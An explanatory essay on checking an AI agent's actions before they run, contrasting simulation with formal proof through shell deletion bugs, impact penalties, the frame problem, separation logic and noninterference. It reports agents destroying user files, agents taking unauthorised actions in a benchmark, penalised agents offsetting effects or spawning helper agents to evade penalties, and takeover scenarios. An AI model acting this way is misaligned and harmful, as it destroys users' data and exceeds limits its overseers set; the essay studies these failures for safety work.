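# Proving that an action has no effect versus simulating its consequences

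## Two ways to check an action before it is taken

In computing, an agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or steering a robot. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so whoever is responsible for the agent may want evidence beforehand that certain things will not change. One way is to prove mathematically that the action leaves those things unchanged. Another is to simulate the action by running it on a copy, or in a computer model of the surroundings, and observing what happens.

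A single line of code is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose a programmer has asked an AI agent to tidy up a project. Building software leaves intermediate files behind, and in this project they sit in the folder `/srv/app/build`. The agent writes this script:

```
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

The command `rm` deletes files on Unix systems such as Linux, and the letters `-rf` make it delete whole folders without asking for confirmation. When the script runs, the shell (the program that executes these commands) replaces the variable `$BUILD_DIR` with whatever text it holds at that moment, and replaces the star with the names of the items in that folder. The agent claims that the script will remove the build files and change nothing else.

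"Nothing else" is too vague to check, and it is strictly false because running any program has other effects, such as warming the processor. The programmer needs a specification, a precise statement of what must hold. A reasonable one here is that no file outside `/srv/app/build` changes.

### Running the script on a copy

The programmer copies the machine, runs the script on the copy, and compares the files before and after. On the copy, `BUILD_DIR` is set to `/srv/app/build`, so the script deletes the build files and leaves everything else unchanged. A simulation like this, run forward from a single starting state, is called a rollout.

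Copying a whole machine is slow, and Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe a tool, `try`, that gets much the same result without a copy. A command run under `try` can read the machine's real files, but a layered filesystem diverts every change it makes into a temporary folder. When the command ends, `try` lists the changes, and the user applies or discards them. One of the paper's examples closely resembles the script above. A language model is asked for a script that cleans up the folder containing the script, and it writes one line that finds the script's location and deletes everything there. When the script is called from certain paths, it fails to find its location and deletes every file the user has permission to delete. Under `try`, the list of changes includes `/home` and `/etc`, and the user can discard them.

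The script does harm only when called from certain paths, so a user who happens to call it from a harmless one gets a harmless list and learns nothing about the other paths.

One rollout is enough for some purposes. If the programmer runs the script under `try` on the machine it is meant for, and then applies the recorded changes instead of running the script again, the rollout has started from the relevant state and shows what will change, at least as far as files go. But one rollout is not enough if the script will run again, every night or on a million customers' computers, from states that nobody has tried.

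### Proving it for every starting state

A proof needs a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. For the clean-up script, a state of the model records the value of every variable and the content of every file, and each command has a rule for how it changes the state. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, write the rule for `rm` as a condition before the command and a condition after it. If a file or folder exists at the given path before the command, then afterwards nothing exists there and the command reports success.

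Call the set of starting states that the model allows *S*, and the build folder *B*. The claim to prove is then:

*after*(*s*, *f*) = *without*(*s*, *f*), for every state *s* in *S* and every file *f* outside *B*

Here *after*(*s*, *f*) is the content of file *f* once the script has run from state *s*, and *without*(*s*, *f*) is its content if the script never runs. A simulation tests the same equation, but only for the states someone has tried. A proof has to cover "all possible executions, not just a subset", as Lazarek, Jung and colleagues put it.

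To prove that the script affects only `/srv/app/build`, the prover must show that every item in the folder `"$BUILD_DIR"/` lies inside it, whatever text `BUILD_DIR` contains, because the script deletes all of those items. Nothing in the script restricts that text. If it is empty, `"$BUILD_DIR"/*` becomes `/*`, and `/` is the root folder, which contains every other folder on the machine. The proof fails, but the attempt is useful because it reveals a starting state in which the script does harm.

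The prover adds the condition that *v* equals `/srv/app/build` and tries again. Every path the script deletes now begins with the right folder name. But on Unix a folder name can be a link, which points to another place on the disk. If a colleague has replaced `/srv/app/build` with a link to `/srv/shared`, the script empties the shared folder instead. So the proof also needs the condition that the path still leads to the build folder after the system has followed all links.

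| Starting state | What the script deletes | Specification holds? |
|---|---|---|
| `BUILD_DIR` is `/srv/app/build`, an ordinary folder | Build files | Yes |
| `BUILD_DIR` is empty | Everything the user may delete | No |
| `BUILD_DIR` is a single slash | Everything the user may delete | No |
| `BUILD_DIR` is `/srv/app/build`, a link to `/srv/shared` | Shared files | No |

The rollout on the copy tested only the harmless state. The proof succeeds when both conditions are assumed, and the script can check them before it deletes anything.

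Programmers already know about the empty variable, and ShellCheck, a widely used program that scans shell scripts for common mistakes, has a rule for it. *SC2115* recommends writing `${BUILD_DIR:?}`, which makes the command fail if the variable is empty or unset. This is a good habit, but it prevents only one of the bad states in the table. The check still passes if the variable contains a lone slash or the path of a link.

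### Accidents of this kind

The rule's example uses the variable `STEAMROOT`, a reference to a 2015 accident with Steam, Valve's game store. Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone's User Data* (2024) recounts that a Linux user moved his Steam folder to another drive, left a link in its old place and started the program. Steam crashed, and while trying to reinstall itself, it deleted everything he owned on the machine and its attached backup drive.

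In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues show how a variable in Steam's script could end up empty. The script finds its own folder by taking the path used to call it and removing the last slash and everything after it. If a user runs it as `/opt/steam/update.sh`, it gets `/opt/steam`. If a user runs it from inside its own folder as `update.sh`, the path has no slash to remove, so the script tries to enter a folder named `update.sh`, which does not exist. Because that fails, the script never runs the next command, which would have printed the folder's name, and `STEAMROOT` is left empty. About 340 lines later, the script deletes everything under `"$STEAMROOT/"`.

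None of this happens when an ordinary installation is started in the ordinary way. Valve said at the time that it had received "only a handful" of reports and had not yet reproduced the bug, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. Its engineers were in effect running rollouts from starting states that did not trigger it.

AI agents have since repeated both mistakes. In September 2026 SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent that was rebuilding a test environment. Junctions are the Windows counterpart of links to folders. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those in under two minutes. (`rm` removes a link that it meets inside a folder without following it. Other deletion code is not always so careful.)

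A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for a script to clear up the temporary files that AI agents leave behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, ended up testing whether the script was safe. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), the test passed, correctly marking the home folder as a target that the script must not delete. But when the model cleaned up after the test, it reused a variable that still held the path of the home folder. Guillemot lost 700 GB of data and a week's work. The check may well have been right about the script, but nobody had checked the test's own cleanup command, which ran on the live machine and caused the loss.

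### Sound methods and false alarms

A method is sound if it never certifies an action as safe when that action breaks the specification in the model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a method that rejects every script is sound. The drawback is false alarms, which are harmless actions that the method fails to certify.

Lazarek, Jung and colleagues repaired the Steam script by adding a test that works out the full path `STEAMROOT` leads to and allows the deletion only if that path is not the root folder. ShellCheck still warned about the deletion, which was a false alarm. They then changed one character, turning "is not" into "is", so that the script could delete nothing except the entire disk. ShellCheck did not detect that this version was certain to be wrong, because it matches patterns in a script's text and the two texts are nearly identical.

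To tell them apart, a tool has to work out what the script does. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues built SaSh, which uses symbolic execution. It steps through a script with symbols in place of actual values, so one pass can represent many runs. In the Steam script, SaSh gives `STEAMROOT` the symbol *x*. At the command that enters the folder, it creates two branches. If the command succeeds, *x* is the current folder, and if it fails, *x* is empty. SaSh follows both branches to the deletion and passes the conditions it has collected to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. On the branch where *x* is empty, the constraints describe a state in which the script deletes the root folder's contents, so SaSh prints a warning. This took 4.8 seconds on the full 450-line script.

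In the paper's evaluation, SaSh found 115 of the 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions. ShellCheck found 42 of the bugs and still warned about seven that the repairs had removed.

A script that passes SaSh without a warning is not proved safe, because SaSh is deliberately optimistic. It assumes that a command either succeeds completely or fails completely, considers failure only where the script branches on it, and by default follows a loop for three iterations. This design gives up soundness to avoid false alarms. Nearly every script does something dangerous in some sufficiently strange environment, so a tool that reported all of those cases would flag almost every deletion.

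The bug that SaSh missed is in a Debian installation script. With a certain option, the script prints a list of packages and then deletes the folder that the user named. SaSh's specification permits this because scripts are often meant to delete a folder that the user has named, so more computing time would not have helped SaSh find the bug.

### What both methods take for granted

Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct without proof. For the clean-up script, this includes the model's account of the shell, the rule for `rm`, the solver and the hardware. Parts of the base are easy to overlook. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues write that their repaired script will never delete from the root folder in any execution or environment, but this holds only where `realpath`, the small utility the script uses to work out the full path, works. If `realpath` is missing,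 the script gets empty text instead of a path. Empty text is not a slash, so the test passes and the deletion goes ahead, with `STEAMROOT` possibly empty as before.

The rules for commands are the largest part of that base. SaSh's rules were written by hand for a small set of commands, and it uses an empty rule for any other command. This is a sensible default for a bug finder, but a proof that an action has no effect would then assume what it is meant to prove. *Caruca* (2025) presents a way to produce such rules automatically, by running each command and recording its requests to the operating system and the state of the files before and after. This improves coverage a good deal, but a proof about all states can then rest on rules inferred from a limited number of trial runs.

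The model can also be too simple. SaSh's model of the disk maps each path to one of three states (file, folder or deleted) and has no state for a link. In a model without links, the proof for the clean-up script needs only the condition on the variable to succeed. The proof would be valid, but running the script would still delete the shared folder.

Simulation also depends on a model, because the copy is itself a model. By default, `try` captures changes to files, but unless a separate option cuts off the network, a request to delete something on a remote server is actually sent. Roboticlab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, a teaching text, explains that virtual tests of autonomous systems are cheaper, safer and much easier to observe than physical ones, but introduce inaccuracy because they are a model of reality. Proof and simulation sometimes share a model,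 so an error in it could mislead both a prover and a tester. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes one such model, Smoosh, a formal account of the shell that can run scripts with either real or simulated requests to the operating system.

Both methods also compare a world with the action to a world without it. On an idle copy, the files from before the script ran are an adequate substitute for the world without it. On a busy machine, other programs keep writing to their logs, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute every new line to the script. The fair test is to run two copies side by side, one with the script and one without, and compare them. This is why the equation above has *without*(*s*, *f*) on its right-hand side. Computer security has a related but stricter condition called noninterference.

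### The order of work

Anyone producing or judging such a check starts with the specification, because neither a proof nor a simulation can make up for protecting the wrong things. The next step is to choose whether to prove, simulate, or do some of each. This depends heavily on the effort involved, and a one-off deletion on a backed-up laptop hardly justifies a proof. A favourable result still needs to be audited by examining the trusted base and comparing the model with the actual machine. If the agent proposing the action also produced the evidence, the reviewer must decide how far to trust its safety argument.

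## Deciding what "no effect" should mean

Even the clean-up script's narrow specification, that no file outside the build folder changes, can be too strict. Deleting files briefly occupies the disk, so on a busy machine a web server may write its next log entry three milliseconds later than it would have without the script, giving the entry a different timestamp. Because the log is outside the build folder, that difference violates the specification.

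Physics makes this much worse. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that, from a physical point of view, "everything done or not done has an ...". The processor warms the air, the warm air pushes other air, and the disturbance spreads to everything it has time to reach. A check for any unintended effect would therefore flag both deleting the build files and deleting the whole disk, so it cannot help anyone choose between actions.

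A usable definition of "no effect" must specify what to compare the action with, which things count, what period to cover, and whether to compare single courses of events or probabilities.

### Comparing with doing nothing

The world used for comparison is called the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried three baselines on an agent in small grid worlds. The agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward, and loses more of it the more the world differs from the baseline.

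The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent is penalised for that, so it takes the dish off the belt. An agent with this baseline has an incentive to keep the world from changing, including the parts that other people are using. Under two of the three ways of measuring the difference from the baseline, it scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, which is worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty.

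Comparing with the null action (doing nothing) removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In a second test, the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as an impact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

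The third baseline assumes that the agent did nothing at its latest step only, and keeps everything it did before. This stopped the offsetting in every version tested, but it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two rollouts, one from the state after the action and one from the state after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. This definition of an effect includes a simulation, so proving that an action has no effect requires proving something about that simulation.

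Some offsetting is also desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain how the stepwise penalty fails here in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase indoors. The stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and by the same amount whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

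Doing nothing is not always safe. If the agent is driving on a highway, the null action probably ends in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, with doing nothing as the baseline, the agent could spill coffee all over the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to work out such a default for each task.

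For a script that runs once, the second and third baselines are the same, and the null action is not starting the script. The term *without*(*s*, *f*) in the script's specification represents this case. The difficulties above arise when an agent acts repeatedly, or when something bad will happen unless it acts.

### A world in which the AI was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a definition that would hold for a very powerful AI with a crude goal, such as making paperclips. Their AI maximises

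*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures success at the goal, *R* is the penalty for impact and *μ* sets how heavily the penalty weighs. They put an upper limit on *u*, and one that is easy to approach, so that the AI has little to gain from drastic measures.

The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To define that world precisely, the AI's start depends on a signal that passes through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas. *X* is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and not-*X* is the event that the gas blocks the signal. Blocking is very unlikely, but its probability is above zero, so the probability of any future given not-*X* is well defined. The AI sits in a sealed room so that people outside do not react merely to seeing it on.

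Comparing complete worlds would be hopeless, because no world with the running AI in it is also a world without it. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each world by a very long list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on the whole list belong to the same cell. One version of the penalty is then

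*R* = the largest value, over all cells *V*, of |P(*V* given *X*) − P(*V* given not-*X*)|

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables, but the penalty is only as good as the AI's predictions.

The formula has a flaw that a small example brings out. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely cells, and that with it there are a million different ones, also equally likely. The two futures have nothing in common, yet no single cell's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so *R* is 0.000001. Adding up the differences over all cells and halving the total gives 1, the highest possible value, which is surely the right answer here. With billions of variables nearly every cell is improbable, so this matters in practice. (Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer versions of the maximum could work.)

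The sum is stricter, so it is more sensitive to a badly chosen list of variables. A single variable that reliably reveals whether the AI is on would push the sum to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption for this kind of reason, though they allow the list to include the whole county's consumption.

They hope that a long and varied list will be enough, since an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of a billion unrelated quantities. That is plausible for a takeover of the world, but much less so for a quiet harm such as changing one patient's prescription, which leaves Dhaka and Shanghai as they were. Physics can't supply the list either, because somebody has to decide that lives count for more than planetary orbits. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an argument about an AI whose actions tip the Earth very slightly off balance,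 so that in a billion years the planets' orbits have shifted noticeably. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

When to check for effects is a separate decision. In the forum post *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong proposed examining a slice of the future 50 years ahead and requiring that even a far more capable reasoner could not tell from it whether the AI had existed. A commenter objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. The respondent said that the AI would also have to rebuild human societies, complete with false memories, and catch the light that had already left the solar system, but accepted checking at more than one date and suggested covering the whole interval between two dates.

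Counting effects over a longer period is not always better. Suppose the clean-up script frees 20 GB at two in the morning and, when it finishes, no file outside the build folder has changed. An hour later, a backup job succeeds that would otherwise have run out of space. The programmer is glad to have the new backup file, but a test that covered the whole night would count it as an effect of the script.

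### Whether small disturbances wash out

Weather is chaotic, so two runs of a weather model that start with a tiny difference end up with different storms in different places. If an AI's electronics disturb the air at all, the later weather will differ from what it would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein give another example, in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They do not want to call the breakfast high-impact, since all sorts of minor things could have swung the result, so they compare probabilities.

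Armstrong had set out an earlier version of the scheme on the forum LessWrong, in *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in the comments that such an AI would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the butterfly effects of its own existence. In his example, someone asks the AI a yes-or-no question, reads the answer and sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel that effect, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

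Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the scheme but thought this objection was wrong. The sneeze may well determine whether the hurricane comes, but so do countless other small events that nobody can predict, which leaves the *probability* of a hurricane the same with or without the sneeze. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as depending on whether the number of events that occur, out of a million, is odd or even.

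Suppose an agent sets one bit to 0 or 1, and 100 other bits are each independently 1 with probability 0.9. The outcome is whether the total number of 1s among all 101 bits is even or odd. Flipping the agent's bit changes the outcome whatever the other bits are.

To find the effect on the probability, replace each of the 100 bits by +1 if it is 0 and by −1 if it is 1, and multiply them all together. The product is +1 when the number of 1s is even and −1 when it is odd, so its average equals P(even) − P(odd). Each factor averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Because the bits are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

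P(even) − P(odd) = (−0.8)^100 = 0.8^100 ≈ 0.0000000002

If the agent's bit is 0, the probability of an even total is therefore (1 + 0.8^100)/2. If it is 1, even and odd swap, and the probability is (1 − 0.8^100)/2. The difference is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. So an action that changes the outcome every time has almost no effect on its probability.

This is also why the order of operations matters. Armstrong's post says to estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. Someone who estimates the difference between the two worlds directly will get a large number, because they can be sure some hurricane has moved even if they don't know where.

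The result depends on ignorance, though. If the agent can see some of the other bits, only the ones it cannot see contribute a factor of 0.8:

| Bits the agent cannot see | Change in probability when it flips its own bit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000000002 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 |

If the agent is 99.9% sure of each of the 100 bits, the change is about 0.82, which is almost as good as if it saw them. If just one of the bits is a fair coin toss hidden from the agent, the change is exactly zero.

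The calculation also assumes that the parity is the only variable on the list. If the 100 bits are listed too, anyone with the full record can work out what the agent did, and the two distributions do not overlap.

Christiano thought the favourable end of this table was the realistic one, because real weather depends on astronomical numbers of unpredictable events. The commenter wedrifid answered with a case that doesn't require the AI to predict the weather. Someone asks the AI whether a computer program halts, and the program happens to be built so that the answer proves a theorem. The theorem leads to new physics, the physics leads to a new source of energy, and the AI can foresee roughly how people will respond. Refusing to answer has foreseeable consequences too. Yudkowsky endorsed the example and added that one predictable butterfly effect is enough to show that they don't all average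 out. In his own version, the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI does everything it can to reunite them.

Both sides seem to be right about different cases. Chaos washes out the effects that nobody can foresee, and the calculation above shows how thoroughly. But it doesn't wash out a chain of consequences that the agent can follow, and a more capable agent can follow more of them. Lindner and colleagues make the related point that the better an agent predicts the details of its effects, the stronger its incentive to do nothing. Making the agent worse at prediction wouldn't solve this, because it has to predict side effects to avoid them.

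Christiano answered wedrifid by narrowing the definition. He proposed counting only effects outside the AI's box during the next hour, destroying everything in the box except the answer, and reading the answer after the hour is up. Yudkowsky asked whether this was any different from an AI that cares only about the next hour, can output only a fixed number of bits and is then blown up. If not, the safety comes from those limits and the impact measure adds nothing. Christiano replied that it was just a way of formalising "stay in the box", and that he had only meant to defend it against the butterfly objection.

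### Two agents that each have no effect

Comparing with the null action can also fail when there is more than one agent. Suppose two clean-up agents work on the same server, and both have wrongly marked `/srv/shared` for deletion. The first deletes it at 2:00. The second looks at 2:05, finds nothing there and stops. For each agent, the check compares the disk later that morning with how it would have been if that agent had done nothing. Both agents pass, even though the folder is gone. The first passes because the second would have deleted the folder anyway, and the second passes because the folder was already gone when it looked.

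The remedy is to compare with a world in which neither agent acts, but then someone has to know which agents to treat as a group. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems of their approach, and say that the fix they have in mind would patch one problem without ensuring that there are no others. They also use the loophole in an example where an asteroid is approaching and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at it. Alice's penalty covers only worlds in which Bob is off, and in those worlds the laser misses whatever she does. The same holds for Bob, so each counts as having a low impact even though together they save the Earth.

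Some penalties measure impact by how much more the agent becomes able to do. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can get around these penalties by building a second agent, because they don't cover what the second agent can do.

### No effect, no harm and no breach of a limit

People usually want "no effect" because they want no harm, but the two goals can conflict. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that makes a small amount of poison over one that makes a large amount of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight can't fix this, because the penalty doesn't depend on how toxic the waste is. Specifying "no harm" would require rating how bad every possible outcome is, which measuring impact was meant to avoid.

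A stated limit is more modest, since it rules out only certain actions or changes by the agent. Such limits can be written down and checked by a program. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks for AI agents. Each task has a fixed program that checks the record of the agent's actions for any that the user had not authorised. Of 2,211 runs with 11 leading models, 15.2% included an unauthorised action, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, on tasks with an ambiguous request, so an agent may not be able to work out a limit from what the user said, even if a program can check it.

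A guard can also enforce limits while an agent runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions Progent, which uses a policy language to grant each tool call only the permissions it needs.

There are two reasonable ways to write the limit for the clean-up script. The first is the original equation, which compares the script with the null action at the moment the script ends. The second forbids the script from ever writing, renaming or deleting anything outside the build folder. In a model with no other programs, the two limits are nearly the same, though the second also forbids changing a file outside the folder and then restoring it. On a busy server they differ more, since the late log entry breaks the first limit but not the second. The backup file would do the same if the first limit applied until morning.

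The programmer probably meant the second limit, but it still permits harm. If the live website serves its pages from the build folder, the script can take the site down without touching any file outside that folder. Someone who knows what the folder is for has to decide whether the limit gives people the protection they want.

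## Proving that an action leaves something unchanged

Under the model's rule for `rm`, nothing exists at the given path after the command runs. A command that deleted the file and scrambled the rest of the disk would also satisfy this rule, so the rule alone is not enough to prove that the other files survive.

The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this gap in 1969, and it became known as the frame problem. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* recounts that they were trying to prove that a person could start a telephone conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. They had a rule for each step, but the rules didn't exclude the possibility that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish. The proof failed until they added that the person still has the telephone after looking up the number.

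Logicians use frame axioms to state what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with one rule for an object's colour after somebody paints it and another for its position after somebody moves it. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue and then carries it into the garden. The two rules establish that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue. Proving that it is still blue requires a frame axiom stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour. A second frame axiom is needed to state that painting an object doesn't change its position.

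Most actions don't change most facts, so a model with 100 actions and 100 facts needs up to 10,000 statements that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. Soutchanski (2025) counts up to twice as many in *Lecture 1*, because separate axioms are needed to say that a true fact stays true and that a false one stays false.

### One rule for each fact

The computer scientist Ray Reiter found a way to write one rule per fact. For each fact *F*, the author of the model lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and then assumes that both lists are complete. Together they give a single successor-state axiom:

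*F* is true after action *a* if and only if *a* makes *F* true, or *F* was true before and *a* does not make it false.

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, give an axiom for when an object is broken after an action. It is broken if and only if it is fragile and the action was dropping it, the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. To prove that picking up an intact vase leaves it intact, the prover only has to check that picking up is not among the causes. The same axiom can be used to prove that painting the vase or electing a prime minister leaves it intact.

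With 100 facts and 100 actions, this takes 100 successor-state axioms and another 100 that define when each action is possible. (It also takes several thousand statements that differently named actions really are different, but a program can generate those.)

Fewer axioms are needed because the lists are assumed to be complete. If a modeler forgets a frame axiom, some true claim can't be proved and the result is a false alarm, but if the modeler forgets an effect, the successor-state axiom yields a proof that the effect does not happen. The clean-up script can be certified using a model without links because of this kind of omission.

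Indirect effects are easy to forget. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, and a spoon that was resting in the cup comes out too. The method assumes that the author has found and written down all such effects, which Soutchanski calls a strong assumption. The method also assumes that actions happen one at a time, have a single definite outcome and take no time, which is why Soutchanski's lecture describes the frame problem as solved only "sometimes".

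### The robots and the bomb

A proof can be long even when it uses few axioms. Thielscher (1999) says in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that successor-state axioms solve the problem of writing the facts down, but not the problem of reasoning with them. With 100 facts and a plan of 50 actions, a prover that carries each fact forward through each action takes 5,000 steps, nearly all of which confirm that a fact has not changed.

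In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the problem with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot saves the battery by pulling the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

The designers therefore build a second robot that deduces the consequences of an action before taking it. When the bomb goes off, this robot has just finished proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room, "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", until its bomb goes off too.

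A narrow specification keeps a prover from repeating the second robot's mistake of considering irrelevant facts. The clean-up script's specification covers only files outside one folder, so nobody checking the script has to consider the colour of the walls. But a person has to choose the specification, and if they leave out something that matters, they repeat the first robot's mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", but philosophers still dispute whether any set of rules could identify what is relevant in an open-ended world.

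### Proving what the code touches

A computer's memory has billions of cells, so even one axiom per cell is too many. Separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2000, makes these axioms unnecessary. The prover establishes which cells a piece of code uses (its footprint) and concludes that all the others stay unchanged.

O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, builds on an older notation for claims about programs, {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. It means that if *P* is true before the code *C* runs, *Q* is true when it finishes. Separation logic adds the symbol ∗, pronounced "and separately". *P* ∗ *Q* is true if the memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, one of which makes *P* true and the other *Q*. The frame rule is then:

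from {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, conclude {*P* ∗ *F*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *F*}

*F*, the frame, can be any statement about the rest of the memory. The rule is named after the frame problem. *Separation logic and bi-abduction*, from the documentation of Infer, a program analyser built on the rule, traces the word "frame" to animation, where the background stays still while the characters move.

*Software Specification*, a set of teaching notes, applies the rule to a command that stores 2 in the cell that *x* points to. The small claim is that this cell holds 0 before and 2 afterwards. If *y* points to a separate cell holding 0, the frame rule adds that *y*'s cell still holds 0 at the end. With an ordinary "and" in place of "and separately", this would be a mistake, because *x* and *y* could be two names for one cell. (There is a side condition. *C* must not change any variable that *F* mentions, since if the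 code makes *y* point somewhere else, a statement about *y*'s cell is no longer about the same cell.)

The rule works because {*P*} *C* {*Q*} has a stronger meaning in separation logic than before. It also requires that *C* never touch memory outside the part that *P* describes, except for new memory that *C* allocates. Anyone who has proved the small claim has therefore already shown that *C* stays within its footprint.

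O'Hearn's main example is a program that deletes a tree of linked records by deleting the left branch, then the right branch and then the root. The claim is that if the program starts with exactly a tree, it ends with nothing. The prover may assume the claim for smaller trees. While the program deletes the left branch, the root and the right branch are the frame, so that step leaves them unchanged. While it deletes the right branch, the root is the frame. The claim doesn't refer to any other memory, so it holds however much of it there is.

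Folders also form a tree, so the clean-up script could have a similar proof. If the script starts with the build folder and its contents, it ends with an empty build folder, and by the frame rule every other file stays the same. A link from `/srv/app/build` to `/srv/shared` is like having two names for one cell. If the model includes links, the two folders are then not separate, so the starting condition is false and the proof correctly fails because the prover cannot apply the rule.

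### When other people can tell

You may notice that an agent has been at work even if it has touched none of your files, because the disk is fuller or a program is slower. Noninterference means that you can't tell the agent has been at work. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if what the first does, using certain commands, has no effect on what the second can see.

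Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version that is easier to work with. Every action belongs to a party, which may be a user or a program. A history is a sequence of actions by any of the parties. Three functions are needed:

- *run*(*h*) is the state of the machine after the history *h*.
- *output*(*s*, *a*) is what a party sees when it performs action *a* in state *s*.
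- *purge*(*h*, *u*) is the history *h* after deleting every action by a party that must not affect *u*.

The machine is secure if

*output*(*run*(*h*), *a*) = *output*(*run*(*purge*(*h*, *u*)), *a*)

for every history *h*, every party *u* and every action *a* by *u*. Rushby suggests thinking of *a* as an experiment that *u* performs to find out what the others have been doing. If the equation holds, every such experiment fails.

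Noninterference also compares the agent's actions with the null action, but it covers whole histories and must hold for every one of them. This closes the loophole that let two clean-up agents delete `/srv/shared` while each passed its own check. In the history where only the first agent runs, the folder's owner finds it missing but would find it in place if the agent's actions were removed, so the agent fails.

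In another respect, noninterference is more lenient than the script's specification, because it ignores changes that *u* cannot see. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, a file does not exist at first, and the commands for creating and changing it do not interfere with a certain user. Whatever anyone does with those commands, the machine will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist. An agent could therefore fill a folder that *u* cannot see with junk and still satisfy the definition.

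### Reducing all histories to single steps

There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can check them one at a time. Rushby's solution, which develops an earlier one by Goguen and Meseguer, is called unwinding. The prover first decides when two states "look the same" to *u*, and then checks three conditions on single steps:

1. Output consistency: if two states look the same to *u*, every action by *u* gives the same output in both.
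2. Step consistency: if two states look the same to *u*, they still look the same to *u* after the same action in each.
3. Local respect: an action by a party that must not affect *u* leaves the state looking the same to *u*.

To see why these conditions are enough, imagine two copies of the machine that start in the same state. The first runs the full history and the second runs the purged one. When an action is in both histories, both copies perform it, and by step consistency they still look the same to *u*. When an action is only in the full history, the first copy performs it while the second does nothing, and by local respect they still look the same to *u*. At the end *u* performs an experiment on each copy, and by output consistency the results agree.

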